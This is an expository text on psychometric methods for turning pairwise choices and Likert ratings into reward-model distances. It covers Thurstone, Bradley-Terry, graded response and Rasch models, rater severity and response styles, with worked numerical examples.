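The law depends only on the ratio of distance to noise, so doubling both leaves every probability unchanged. Thurstone used this freedom in *A Mental Unit of Measurement*, where he proposed the scatter of impressions of one chosen specimen as the unit for the whole scale. He rejected the older unit, the "just noticeable difference", because experiments had never found a smallest difference that people notice, only a chance of noticing that rises as the difference grows.

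With noise as the unit, a distance describes the raters as well as the responses. Suppose A is better than B by one unit on some common scale, and three groups of raters compare them:

| Standard deviation of each impression | Probability of choosing A | Distance that Case V gives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (careful) | 0.92 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 1.0 |
| 2 (careless) | 0.64 | 0.5 |

The quality gap is the same in each row, but the reported distance varies fourfold. A reward gap of 2 learned from one dataset may therefore not mean the same improvement as a gap of 2 learned from another. Replacing careless annotators with careful ones moves the learned rewards further apart, even if the responses stay the same.

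Pooling raters also distorts the spacing. If half the comparisons come from the careful group and half from the careless one, a true distance of 1 appears as 1.09, but a distance of 3 appears as only 2.06. The careful raters are unanimous at a distance of 3, so only the careless raters' mistakes affect the result.

The noise may come from differences between annotators rather than from carelessness. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions that leads to the formula. Each response has a fixed true utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and each annotator's choice is then completely predictable. The only random element is which annotator gets the pair. Under these assumptions, the unit measures how much annotators disagree with one another.

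### Learning distances from single comparisons

Thurstone's method needs a win rate for each pair, but a preference dataset usually records one choice per pair. Sun and colleagues contrast this with Chatbot Arena, where 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. That is ample data for estimating each model's position. In reward modelling, a dataset of N responses typically has N/2 comparisons, but estimating a separate position for each response takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons.

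A reward model gets around the shortage by computing each reward from the text, which pools the evidence from similar pairs. Fang and colleagues classify it as a Bradley-Terry model in which a response's quality depends entirely on its features, since a generated response has no lasting identity to which a separate score could attach. If raters compare 100 different pairs in which the main difference is that only one answer gives a correct source, and the sourced answer wins 76 times, training moves the reward for giving a source towards log(0.76/0.24) = 1.15, even though raters saw each pair only once. The estimate depends on the pairs being alike in the ways that affect preference. If sources are vital in medical answers but irrelevant in poems, a model that misses the distinction will learn an average reward that is wrong for both.

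Sun and colleagues prove that this can work in principle for a neural network trained on the Bradley-Terry loss. The network receives an embedding of each response, which is a list of numbers that summarises the prompt and the text. As the number of comparisons grows, its predicted probabilities approach the true ones and its reward differences approach the true differences. The proof assumes that the embedding contains everything that determines quality, that quality varies smoothly with the embedding, that training comes close to the best achievable fit, and that raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Because of this last assumption, the proof does not justify using the formula where raters behave differently.

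Sun and colleagues' error bound also shows how fast estimates of distance get worse as choices approach certainty. It contains the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 when p is 0.5 and 101 when p is 0.99. An error of half a percentage point in p therefore shifts the reward gap by 0.02 when p is 0.5 and by around 0.5 when p is 0.99. They conclude that raters should compare responses of fairly similar quality.

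They then argue that many uses of a reward model don't need distances. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, so any rewards in the right order give the same result. A simpler method may be enough for such uses. It labels each response separately as a winner or a loser, trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label, and uses the classifier's log-odds as the reward.

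The conference version, *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025), compared the two methods in more than 12,000 runs, covering six language models and two Anthropic datasets, on helpfulness and harmlessness. An existing reward model supplied the preference labels, with errors added so that between 5% and 38% of them were wrong. Each trained reward model then picked the best of 500 responses. The classifiers generally picked better responses, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Human annotators in the datasets discussed earlier agreed only about two-thirds of the time, so the error rate in real labels is probably higher than 10%.

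The simulated annotators made errors according to the logistic curve, so Bradley-Terry was the correct model of their choices, yet it still tended to do worse than the classifiers. The right link function evidently doesn't guarantee the best ranking when data are limited. But the experiment tested only best-of-N sampling, which depends only on the order of the scores. It leaves open whether the classifiers' scores would work for training that raises the average reward, which also depends on the distances between scores.

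Sun and colleagues also had the simulated annotator compare responses to different prompts, which improved the reward models substantially. The gain was largest when the two responses to each prompt were of similar quality, and randomly drawn pairs were about that similar. Comparisons across prompts can also help place responses to different prompts on a common scale, because comparisons within prompts don't determine where one prompt's zero point lies relative to another's. A person might find it much harder than a reward model to say whether a recipe is better than a piece of legal advice.

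### When one scale doesn't fit

Every model that computes a probability from a difference in position, using the same curve for all pairs, implies strong stochastic transitivity. This means that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two. Fang and colleagues report recent doubts that this property holds in real applications, along with statistical tests for it. Some researchers now assume only weak stochastic transitivity, which requires A to beat C at least half the time, and others drop transitivity.

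A group can violate even the weak version while each member is consistent. Suppose a third of raters care most about accuracy and rank the responses A, B, C; a third care most about brevity and rank them B, C, A; and a third care most about tone and rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two-thirds of the votes. No positions on a line can reproduce these majorities. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair, even though two-thirds of raters agree on each one. One remedy is a mixture model, which gives each group of raters its own positions, though Fang and colleagues call such models notoriously difficult to analyse.

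A cycle in a few single choices is much weaker evidence. If three responses are equally good and the rater forms fresh impressions for each comparison, the three choices will form a cycle by chance a quarter of the time.

Unequal noise violates strong transitivity in a different way. Thurstone described two specimens of equal quality, one easy to judge and the other ambiguous, both better than a third. For example, if B and C both lie one unit above A, with noise of 0.5 for A and B and 1.5 for C, then B beats A 92% of the time but C beats A only 74% of the time. Because B and C split evenly against each other, strong transitivity would require C to beat A at least 92% of the time.

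Fitting Case V to these rates by least squares places B above C and predicts that B will win 60% of their comparisons, although the two are equally good. The fit has moved C, the ambiguous response, towards the weaker response it was compared with. In AI data this could happen to a joke, or to a technical answer that only some raters can check. Against stronger responses, the same ambiguity would raise a response's estimated quality, because it would win more of those comparisons.

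With normal noise, the better response wins more than half the time however unequal the noise is, so unequal noise alone can't produce a cycle in the true win rates. A cycle points instead to several qualities or several groups of raters. If the rates keep a consistent order but fail the three-response check, Case III may be enough. In *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, Thurstone developed a way to estimate each specimen's noise and a criterion for choosing between Case III and Case V.

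Leaderboards have enough votes to fit a more detailed formula. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), for example, adds correlations between competing models to the paired-comparison formula. A dataset with one comparison per pair can't support a separate noise estimate for each response, but repeating even a small set of comparisons many times would show whether assuming the same noise level for every response is a reasonable approximation for that kind of text.

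## Working out how far apart the rating categories are

A project with only ratings can't apply the law of comparative judgment directly, because it has no pairwise choices to count. But the noise that makes raters choose inconsistently also makes them grade inconsistently, and the threshold model uses this inconsistency to estimate the distances between categories from ratings alone. It assumes that each rater divides the quality scale at a few thresholds and reports the category in which their impression of an item falls.

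A scale from 1 to 5 has four thresholds, τ_1 to τ_4. A rater whose impression of a response is θ + ε gives it a 1 if the impression lies below τ_1, a 2 if it lies between τ_1 and τ_2, and so on up to a 5 above τ_4. If ε is normal with a standard deviation of s, then

P(rating = k) = Φ((τ_k − θ)/s) − Φ((τ_(k−1) − θ)/s)

with τ_0 at minus infinity and τ_5 at plus infinity. Suppose the thresholds are −1.64, −1.04, −0.39 and 0.67 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.71. A response of quality 0.5 then gets a 5 in 40% of ratings, a 4 in 49%, a 3 in 9% and something lower in the remaining 1 or 2%.

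### From sorted piles to the graded response model

Early experimenters tried to make the categories equal by telling raters to space them equally. In the Sanford weight experiment, which Thurstone describes in *Fechner's Law and the Method of Equal-Appearing Intervals*, people sort weighted envelopes into five piles that seem equally spaced. Thurstone ran his own experiment mainly to show the limitations of this method. In the later method of successive intervals, raters only have to keep the categories in order, and the analyst works out the category widths from how ratings of the same item scatter. Muraki, in *Fitting a Polytomous Item Response Model to Likert-Type Data*, traces this approach to a 1952 paper by Edwards and Thurstone.

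Suppose many people rate response X, with 16% rating it below 4 and 69% below 5. On the normal curve, those shares correspond to boundaries at −1.0 and 0.5 relative to X, so category 4 is 1.5 noise units wide. If 50% rate response Y below 4 and 93% below 5, the boundaries are at 0 and 1.48 relative to Y, which gives nearly the same width. By either boundary, X is about one unit above Y. A large difference between the two widths would probably mean that raters' impressions of one response vary more than their impressions of the other.

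In the 1950s, the psychologist Warren Torgerson generalised the method in what he called the law of categorical judgment. The thresholds can now fluctuate too, as when a rater demands more of a 5 on some days than on others. If the fluctuations are independent, the law is

P(rating ≤ k) = Φ((τ_k − θ)/√(s² + t_k²))

where t_k is the standard deviation of threshold k. This is the law of comparative judgment with a threshold in place of the second response.

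Rosner and Kochanski (2009) point out that the equation researchers had long accepted can produce negative probabilities. For example, suppose threshold τ_3 is 0 with a combined standard deviation of 1, and threshold τ_4 is 0.5 with a combined standard deviation of 3. For a response at −2, the chance of a rating of 3 or lower is Φ(2) = 0.98, and the chance of a rating of 4 or lower is Φ(2.5/3) = 0.80. The chance of a rating of exactly 4 is therefore 0.80 − 0.98 = −0.18. In the same paper, *The Law of Categorical Judgment (Corrected)*, they derive a corrected law that includes the fixed-threshold model as a special case.

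The graded response model avoids the problem by giving all the thresholds of an item the same discrimination. Samejima (1969), in *Estimation of Latent Ability Using a Response Pattern of Graded Scores*, developed it for tests that award partial credit, and mentioned attitudes and preferences as other uses. In its logistic form,

P(rating > k) = σ(α(θ − τ_k))

P(rating = k) = σ(α(θ − τ_(k−1))) − σ(α(θ − τ_k))

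The discrimination α describes how sharply ratings rise with quality, so noisier ratings mean a lower α. Because α is the same at every threshold, the curves for successive thresholds are parallel.

In a test, θ is a student's ability, and each question has its own discrimination α and thresholds. For AI ratings, the response replaces the student, and the rater or the rating instructions replace the question. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) fit the model to AI judges this way in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, with one θ for each response and a separate α and set of thresholds for each wording of the judge's prompt.

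### Models that compare neighbouring categories

The other main family of models starts from two neighbouring categories at a time. If a rating is either k or k + 1, the chance that it is the higher one is

P(k + 1, given k or k + 1) = σ(θ − δ_k)

so δ_k is the quality at which the two categories are equally likely. Multiplying the odds for successive pairs gives the relative probability of every category. David Andrich proposed the rating scale model in *A rating formulation for ordered response categories* (1978). It uses one pattern of spacing for all items and lets each item shift the whole pattern up or down. Geoff Masters's partial credit model of 1982 lets every item have its own spacing.

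The choice between the rating scale model and the partial credit model matters when raters score several aspects. If they often give a 5 for honesty but rarely for helpfulness, a shared pattern of spacing may fit both badly. With a single overall rating there is only one pattern to estimate, so the two models are equivalent, as Linacre shows in *The Partial Credit Model and the One-Item Rating Scale Model*. Choi and colleagues chose the graded response model because judge prompts can differ in sensitivity, and the partial credit model assumes equal discrimination across them.

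The δ values are easy to mistake for thresholds because most software prints them under that name. Winsteps' *Rating scale conceptualization*, a help page for a widely used program, gives an example with 378 ratings of "dislike", 620 of "neutral" and 852 of "like". Three definitions of the boundaries give three widths for "neutral":

| Boundary | Position | Width of "neutral" |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring categories equally likely | ±0.86 | 1.72 |
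| Half of ratings fall above, half below | ±1.00 | 2.00 |
| Expected score halfway between two digits | ±1.19 | 2.38 |

All three definitions describe the same fitted model. The second has the same meaning as Thurstone's thresholds, so it is the one to use when comparing results with the graded response model. Masters (1992), in *Rasch-Andrich Thresholds and Rasch-Thurstone Thresholds*, recommends it for interpreting a scale and writes that the δ values are not thresholds as most people understand the term. Masters calls the δ values step parameters, but Andrich, in *Thresholds, Steps and Rating Scale Conceptualization*, objects to "steps" because the model describes where people are and involves no movement. Verhelst and Verstralen, in *Some Considerations on the Partial Credit Model*, also reject interpreting these parameters as the difficulties of successive steps in solving a problem.

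Andrich's 1978 paper also shows that scoring successive categories with successive integers is justified when discrimination is equal at all the boundaries, because the sum of the digits then contains everything the ratings reveal about θ. This does not make the digits equally spaced in quality. In the Winsteps example, with the categories numbered 0 to 2, the expected score rises from 1 to 1.5 over a distance of 1.19 but never quite reaches 2, however good the item is.

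### Distances from the shares of each rating

Many datasets contain only one rating per response, which rules out the successive-intervals calculation. We can still estimate the distances between categories from the share of ratings in each one, but this requires an assumption about the whole pool of responses.

Suppose raters grade 1,000 responses once each and give 5% of them a 1, 10% a 2, 20% a 3, 40% a 4 and 25% a 5. Assume their impressions across the pool follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The shares below the four boundaries are 5%, 15%, 35% and 75%, and Φ⁻¹ turns these into thresholds of −1.64, −1.04, −0.39 and 0.67.

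The average impression within a category follows from the height of the normal curve at its edges. With φ(t) = e^(−t²/2)/√(2π),

average for category k = (φ(τ_(k−1)) − φ(τ_k)) / share of category k

For category 4, this gives (0.370 − 0.318)/0.40 = 0.13. The full set is:

| Rating | Share | Upper threshold | Average impression | Step from the rating below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | −1.64 | −2.06 | – |
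| 2 | 10% | −1.04 | −1.30 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 20% | −0.39 | −0.69 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 40% | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 25% | – | 1.27 | 1.14 |

The step from 4 to 5 is nearly twice the step from 2 to 3. Category 4 is wide because it holds 40% of the pool, so an average 4 lies well below the boundary with 5.

### Likert's case for the plain digits

Likert tried both solutions in 1932. His "sigma" method gave each answer the average position of its share on the normal curve, which is the calculation in the table. His simple method used the digits 1 to 5. People's total scores under the two methods correlated at about 0.99, and he recommended the digits because they saved much work. *A Study of the Likert Technique of Attitude Scale Construction* describes a further comparison, in which Likert had people answer a scale of attitudes to war both on five levels of approval and in the way Thurstone's method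 required. He concluded that the simple method was just as valid and took much less labour.

Likert wanted to order people by their totals over many statements. If the digits overstate a step on one statement and understate it on another, the errors partly cancel in the total. But a conversion for a single pair of responses depends on only one step, so any error in that step isn't averaged out.

The correlation is also a weak test of spacing. In the five-category example, the digits and the normal-curve positions correlate at 0.99 across the 1,000 single ratings, without any summing. Yet the steps from 2 to 3 and from 4 to 5 are equal when scored by the digits, while one is nearly double the other when scored by the normal curve. Any two scorings that rise together will correlate highly when most of the ratings fall in a few categories.

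### From distances to a preference probability

The positions in the table describe impressions, which combine the quality of a response with the noise in one rating of it. To separate the two, we need the reliability of the ratings, which is the share of the variance in impressions that comes from real differences in quality. Suppose it is 0.5, so quality and noise each have a variance of 0.5.

This is a plausible figure for human raters. If comparing responses is about as noisy as rating them, two people with independent noise agree about which of two randomly chosen responses is better with probability ½ + arcsin(0.5)/π, or two-thirds. Annotators in the human datasets discussed earlier agree at close to this rate.

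If response A gets a 5 and response B a 3, the calculation has four steps.

1. **Estimate the two qualities.** A response that gets a 5 has probably benefited from some luck, so its expected quality is closer to the pool's average than the impression was. Multiplying the average impressions by the reliability gives 0.5 · 1.27 = 0.64 for A and 0.5 · (−0.69) = −0.34 for B. The expected gap is 0.98.
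2. **Add up the remaining uncertainty.** If the exact impression were known, quality would still have a variance of 0.5 · (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. The rating gives only a range of impressions, whose variance is 0.24 within category 5 and 0.03 within category 3. Multiplying these by 0.5² and adding them to 0.25 gives 0.31 for A and 0.26 for B, or 0.57 in total.
3. **Find the chance that A is better.** It is Φ(0.98/√0.57) = Φ(1.30) = 0.90.
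4. **Find the chance that a fresh rater prefers A.** The new rater forms new impressions of both responses, each with a noise variance of 0.5, which raises the total to 1.57. The chance is Φ(0.98/√1.57) = Φ(0.78) = 0.78.

The same calculation for three pairs of ratings gives:

| Ratings of A and B | Expected gap in quality | Chance that A is better | Chance that a fresh rater prefers A |
|---|---|---|---|
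| 5 and 3 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 5 and 4 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| 3 and 2 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

A quicker version treats every impression as if it lay at its category's average, which gives 0.79, 0.68 and 0.60 in the last column. The formula based on the difference over the range gives 0.625 for both one-point gaps.

The last two columns measure different things, and using the wrong one would distort training. The Bradley-Terry formula describes raters' choices, so the soft label for the pair rated 5 and 3 should be 0.78, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.3. A label of 0.90 would push the gap to 2.2, as though future raters judged without noise.

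Step 2 treats the remaining uncertainty about each quality as normal. It is slightly skewed, but the approximation changes the results by less than half a percentage point. The calculation also assumes that all raters share one set of thresholds, which they rarely do, and that their errors on A and B are independent.

The 0.78 chance that a fresh rater prefers A also assumes that A and B are random draws from the whole pool. In practice they usually answer the same prompt, and some prompts are harder to answer well than others. If half of the variation in quality lies between prompts, two responses to the same prompt tend to be closer in quality than two random responses, so more of the gap between their ratings is likely to be noise. The chance then drops to 0.71. A dataset with several rated responses per prompt can be used to estimate how much of the variation lies between prompts.

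Software for the graded response model usually reports the same results in a different unit, setting the standard deviation of quality to 1, whereas the worked example set the standard deviation of impressions to 1. Samejima converted to this unit by dividing each normal-curve threshold by the item's factor loading, which here is the square root of the reliability. Dividing the four thresholds by √0.5 gives −2.33, −1.47, −0.54 and 0.95.

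### What the spacing rests on

The shares alone don't determine the distances. They show how many responses lie between two thresholds, and only an assumed shape for the pool turns that number into a width. Suppose instead that most responses are nearly as good as the best, with numbers falling off exponentially towards the worst. The same shares then give quite different positions, although impressions again have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

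| Rating | Normal pool | Pool with a long lower tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.06 | −3.00 |
| 2 | −1.30 | −1.35 |
| 3 | −0.69 | −0.41 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 1.27 | 0.86 |

With a long lower tail, the step from 4 to 5 is only about half the step from 2 to 3, whereas the normal-curve calculation on the same data made it the larger of the two. A pool of responses from strong models that occasionally fail completely could plausibly have a long lower tail, and a pool that mixes weak and strong models could have two humps. The digits correlate at 0.97 even with the long-tailed positions, which is another reason not to rely on correlations here.

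Samejima acknowledged that we have no strictly objective way to compare gaps at different places on the scale without something outside the test. She suggested choosing the version of the scale that has a linear relationship with an important external variable. For preference probabilities, the obvious external variable is actual choices between responses.

Repeated ratings of the same responses are useful before any choices are available because they show how much impressions of a single response vary. The analyst can then measure category widths against that variation, as in the successive-intervals example. This method requires the analyst to assume a shape for the noise instead of for the pool of responses. That assumption is often easier to defend because many small influences contribute to the noise.

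Two ratings per response are enough to check the assumed shape of the quality distribution. If quality is normally distributed and reliability is 0.5, the worked example implies that a response with one 5 should get a second 5 about 48% of the time. Four thresholds and one reliability predict all 25 cells in the table of first and second ratings, so a wrong shape may show up as a mismatch between predicted and observed frequencies.

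Repeated ratings also provide the reliability, which affects the answer at least as much as the spacing does. For the 5 and the 3, with the same thresholds, the chance that a fresh rater prefers A is 0.67 if the reliability is 0.3, 0.78 if it is 0.5, and 0.95 if it is 0.8. A single rating per response can't distinguish these cases, because noisy raters judging very similar responses could produce the same share of ratings in each category as careful raters judging varied ones. A project also shouldn't reuse one pool's reliability for another. Filtering out weak responses, for example, reduces the real variation but not the noise, so reliability falls.

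Published reliabilities often describe an average of several ratings, which is more reliable than one. For helpfulness ratings on the HelpSteer2 dataset, Choi and colleagues report a reliability of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.67 for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Reliability here is the share of variation in estimated quality that reflects real differences rather than uncertainty in the estimates. But each estimate draws on four ratings, each made with a slightly different wording of the prompt. The Spearman-Brown formula, which corrects for the number of ratings, gives about 0.57 and 0.34 for a single rating. Even these figures probably overstate how well one rating predicts a different rater's preference, because a judge that misreads a response under one wording is likely to misread it under the others.

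### Squeezed and disordered thresholds

A category that raters hardly use provides little evidence about its width. In one of Samejima's examples, 883 students received scores from 0 to 3 on a puzzle. Only 20 of them scored 1, and the estimated thresholds on either side of that score were −0.148 and −0.067, only 0.081 apart. If two neighboring thresholds on a 1-to-5 scale are this close, raters may see no real difference between two of the labels, or the pool may contain few responses of that quality. Clearer label descriptions would help in the first case, and a more varied pool would help in the second.

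Unused categories are a bigger problem. Choi and colleagues give the example of a judge that returns only 3, 4 and 5 on a five-point scale, which leaves two thresholds to estimate instead of four. The data then contain no information about how bad a response must be to get a 1 or a 2. If the judge later gives a 1, the conversion cannot place it on the scale.

Extreme categories are hard to locate even when they contain some ratings. With 1,000 ratings, the standard error of the threshold above the bottom category is about 0.07 if that category holds 5% of the ratings and about 0.15 if it holds 0.5%. The average position of the responses in a rare bottom category is even less certain, because it depends on the shape of a tail that the ratings don't show. Prior assumptions also have more influence where data are scarce. Choi and colleagues give each threshold a normal prior with a mean of 0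 and a standard deviation of 1, which would pull the estimate of a threshold whose true value is −2.33 towards the middle unless enough ratings fell below it.

In the adjacent-category models, a little-used category can produce disordered values. Suppose a three-category scale has fitted values of δ_1 = 0.5 and δ_2 = −0.5. At a quality of 0, the categories have probabilities of 38%, 23% and 38%, and the middle one is not the most likely rating at any quality. *Rating Scales, Disordering and Inferential Falsification* reports that Andrich calls this a "falsification of the ordering of the categories". The article itself says the scale is easier to interpret when each category becomes the most likely in turn, because the most likely rating then always rises with quality.

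Disordered thresholds are a smaller problem for a conversion to probabilities than they sound. In this example, the points at which half the ratings fall above and half below are −0.30 and 0.30, which are in the right order, so the middle category is just narrow. In the graded response model, a similar pattern would appear as thresholds close together, because that model always keeps them in order.

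Analysts can check whether the categories themselves are out of order by comparing the average quality of the responses in each one, preferably estimated from other ratings of the same responses. In the Winsteps example, the averages rise from −0.87 for "dislike" to 0.13 for "neutral" and 2.24 for "like". If responses rated 3 had a lower average than those rated 2, raters would probably be using the middle of the scale to mean something else, such as "can't tell".

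One category in Samejima's puzzle data seems to have been mixed in this way. On one puzzle, 140 students earned partial credit for finding the first clues. The model predicted that about 5 of them would solve three or fewer of 12 other puzzles, but 37 did. Samejima suggested that students had reached the partial solution by more varied kinds of reasoning than the model allows for. In such cases better estimates of the thresholds don't help, because the category has no single place on the scale.

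If the order of the categories is sound but one is rarely used, the simplest remedy is to merge it with a neighbour. Merging 1 and 2 in the worked example gives the combined category an average impression of −1.55 and doesn't change the other three. Muraki tested merging on 5,000 simulated people answering five questions on a five-point scale. When he merged two and then three of the middle categories, the estimated locations and discriminations of the questions changed by no more than 0.02, and their standard errors rose slightly. He advises against merging without further checks when discrimination differs a lot between questions. Estimates from the partial credit model aren't stable in this way, because a merged category fits the model's formula only in special cases.

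Merging categories also erases preferences between them, so a response rated 1 and a response rated 2 become tied at 0.5 if those categories are merged. It is better for a published dataset to keep the original ratings and merge categories only while estimating the thresholds, so that later users with more data can separate the categories again.

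## Allowing for raters who use the scale differently

The calculations so far assumed that every rater has the same thresholds. In practice, thresholds vary between raters, so if different people rate different responses, we can mistake that variation for a difference in response quality.

The five-point scale in the previous section has thresholds at −1.64, −1.04, −0.39 and 0.67. Suppose a lenient rater's thresholds are all 0.5 lower and a severe rater's are all 0.5 higher. The lenient rater then gives a 4 to impressions between −0.89 and 0.17, and the severe rater gives a 4 to impressions between 0.11 and 1.17. The average impression behind a 4 is −0.33 for the lenient rater and 0.58 for the severe rater. If the reliability is 0.5, as before, a fresh rater would prefer the severe rater's 4 to the lenient rater's 4 about 64% of the time, even though the two ratings are equal.

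The same gap creates preferences between equally good responses. Suppose two responses have the same quality, 0.3, and each rater grades one of them. The lenient rater's response gets the higher rating 67% of the time and the lower rating 7% of the time, and they tie the rest of the time. A project that converts these ratings into preferences will mostly record a preference for whichever response the lenient rater happened to grade.

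A rater's severity cancels out when they choose between two responses, because it affects both equally. Having the same person rate both responses therefore removes most of the problem. Some remains because the gap between a 4 and a 5 covers a different range of quality for a severe rater than for a lenient one.

### Centring and standardising

The simplest correction subtracts each rater's average rating. If both raters in the example grade large random samples from the pool, the lenient one averages 4.17 and the severe one 3.16. After centring, the lenient 4 becomes −0.17 and the severe 4 becomes +0.84. Standardising goes a step further and divides by the standard deviation of the rater's ratings:

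z = (rating − rater's mean) / rater's standard deviation

This also corrects for raters who spread their ratings more widely than others.

Both corrections assume that the raters saw equally good responses. If one rater graded only a strong model and another only a weak one, centring sets both models' averages to zero and erases the difference the project was meant to measure. If a rater saw only near-identical responses, dividing by the standard deviation stretches the trivial differences between them to the size of other raters' large ones, the same problem it had with Whitfill and Slocum's prices. Random assignment makes the assumption reasonable for raters with many ratings, but an average of ten ratings typically has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so centring on it replaces some of the bias with noise. Analysts can limit this noise by shrinking the averages of raters with few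 ratings towards the overall average.

Centring removes real differences in average opinion along with differences in how people use the scale, even when everyone rates the same materials. In *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026), people in three countries each gave 36 ratings from 1 to 5. The average was 2.70 in Japan, 1.98 in Argentina and 1.97 in Italy. Standardising within each person keeps the pattern of higher and lower ratings but removes the difference in level, which the study attributes to response style. If the Japanese participants really had stronger impressions of the music, standardising would remove that difference too.

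### A severity term

The many-facet Rasch model estimates severity and quality together, so it can allow for some raters having seen better responses than others. John Linacre introduced it in 1989 as an extension of the models that compare neighbouring categories:

log( P(rating = k + 1) / P(rating = k) ) = θ − λ_j − d_i − δ_k

Here θ is the quality of the response, λ_j is the severity of rater j, d_i is the difficulty of earning high ratings on aspect i, and δ_k is the boundary between neighbouring categories from the previous section. All four are on the same logistic scale. For any response, a one-unit increase in a rater's severity divides the odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring ratings by 2.7.

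The model can separate a rater's severity from the quality of the responses only if raters grade some of the same responses. If two raters share none, adding 1 to the second rater's severity and 1 to the quality of everything that rater graded leaves every probability unchanged. Raters can also be linked indirectly through a chain, with raters 1 and 2 sharing some responses and raters 2 and 3 sharing others, though errors accumulate along a long chain.

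The overlap needed depends on the noise. In the running example, the difference between two raters' impressions of one response has a standard deviation of 1. With 25 shared responses, the standard error of the estimated difference in severity is therefore at least 0.2, and with 100 it is about 0.1. Without overlap, 100 random responses per rater would give about 0.14, but only if the responses really were assigned at random. Severity estimates also go out of date. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the model to work-sample tests, notes that severity can drift and needs monitoring.

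Shared items also let researchers place AI raters on a scale set by human ratings. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used 70 social media comments that each had more than 200 human annotations on ten questions about hatefulness. They fixed the hatefulness scale and the question difficulties at the values estimated from human ratings, then estimated the severity of nine AI models. All nine were less severe than the median person, which on this scale means they were quicker to call a comment hateful. Across 33 models, severity correlated at 0.52 with a general measure of capability, so more capable models tended to call fewer comments hateful.

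A single severity value per model did not fully describe the ratings. Sachdeva and Boudol found significant departures from it in 30 of 90 combinations of model and question. The models applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than their overall severity predicted, and were less likely than predicted to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for genocide. Reversing the order of the questions cut the odds of GPT-OSS 120B choosing the higher of two neighbouring categories by a factor of 1.84. Severity also varied with the group a comment targeted, in 82 of 126 combinations. A correction estimated under one prompt or on one kind of content may therefore not apply to another. The study covers mostly English comments on a single topic, with one sample per comment from each model.

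The direction of the bias also depends on the task and the system. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025), a language model scored teachers' written answers most leniently, an older machine-learning scorer was the strictest, and human raters were in between.

### Response styles

A severity term moves all of a rater's thresholds by the same amount, so it can't describe a rater who favours or avoids the ends of the scale. Suppose one rater has thresholds at −0.6, −0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, and another at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Both average exactly 3 on the worked pool, so centring changes nothing and the severity term is the same for both. But the first rater gives a 1 or 5 in 55% of responses, and the second in only 13%. The average impression behind a 5 is 1.21 for the first rater and 1.94 for the second.

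Giving each rater their own thresholds and discrimination allows for both styles:

P(rating by rater j > k) = σ(α_j(θ − τ_jk))

This is the graded response model with separate parameters for each rater. A rater with closely spaced thresholds gives many extreme ratings, and one with a wide middle category favors the midpoint. Raters must again score some of the same responses, because a noisy rater (low α_j) and an extreme one can produce the same spread of ratings. We can distinguish them only by checking whether other raters also consider the responses they gave 1s bad and the ones they gave 5s good.

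On a five-point scale, the model has five parameters per rater, too many to estimate for a crowdworker who rated a dozen responses. Analysts can add a prior that pulls each rater's parameters towards the group's, so that only raters with enough data differ much from the group.

Simple indices of response style can mislead. In the music study, 48% of Italian ratings were at an end of the scale, compared with 26% of Japanese ones. But the Italian ratings averaged 1.97, so at most about 11% of them can have been 5s, and the rest of the 48% were 1s. The Italian figure therefore mainly reflects low ratings, which call for a different correction from a habit of favouring both ends.

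Elaborate corrections may also be unnecessary for many people. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) found that most survey respondents space the categories evenly or nearly so, and that the remaining differences had little to do with demographic traits, so adjusting by age or country would miss most of the variation in spacing. This finding applies only to spacing, and a rater who spaces categories evenly can still be severe.

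AI graders can show a midpoint style that varies with how hard an answer is to grade. In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 open-weight models assign one of five labels to students' science answers. As answers became harder to grade, the models' errors concentrated on "partially correct", even for answers that experts had called correct, contradictory or irrelevant. Fixed thresholds can't capture this, because a middle rating from such a model can reflect either middling quality or difficulty in judging the answer.

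### Anchoring vignettes

An anchoring vignette is a short fixed description that every respondent rates alongside the survey questions. Since everyone rates the same vignette, differences in its ratings reveal differences in how people use the scale. In the best-known application, published in 2004, the political scientist Gary King and colleagues asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in government. The raw answers were higher in China, but comparing each person's answer with their own vignette ratings put Mexico higher. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) similarly used five vignettes, ranging from generally healthy lives to serious mental and physical illness, to control for how people use a life satisfaction scale from 0 to 10.

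For chatbot ratings, the equivalent is a set of reference responses that every rater grades. These also provide the overlap that the severity and threshold models need. The set has to range from very bad to excellent to locate all four thresholds of a five-point scale. The method assumes that all raters perceive the references in the same way, so a poem that some raters love and others hate would make a poor anchor.

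### Ratings that depend on the batch

A rater's standards also move with whatever else they have just read. In the 1960s, the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed that a rating is a compromise between two tendencies. Under the range principle, raters divide the distance between the worst and best items they have seen into equal parts. Under the frequency principle, they use each category equally often. The judgment on a scale from 0 to 1 is

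J = w · R + (1 − w) · F

where R is the item's position between the worst and best items and F is its rank as a fraction. Experiments usually put w at about 0.5.

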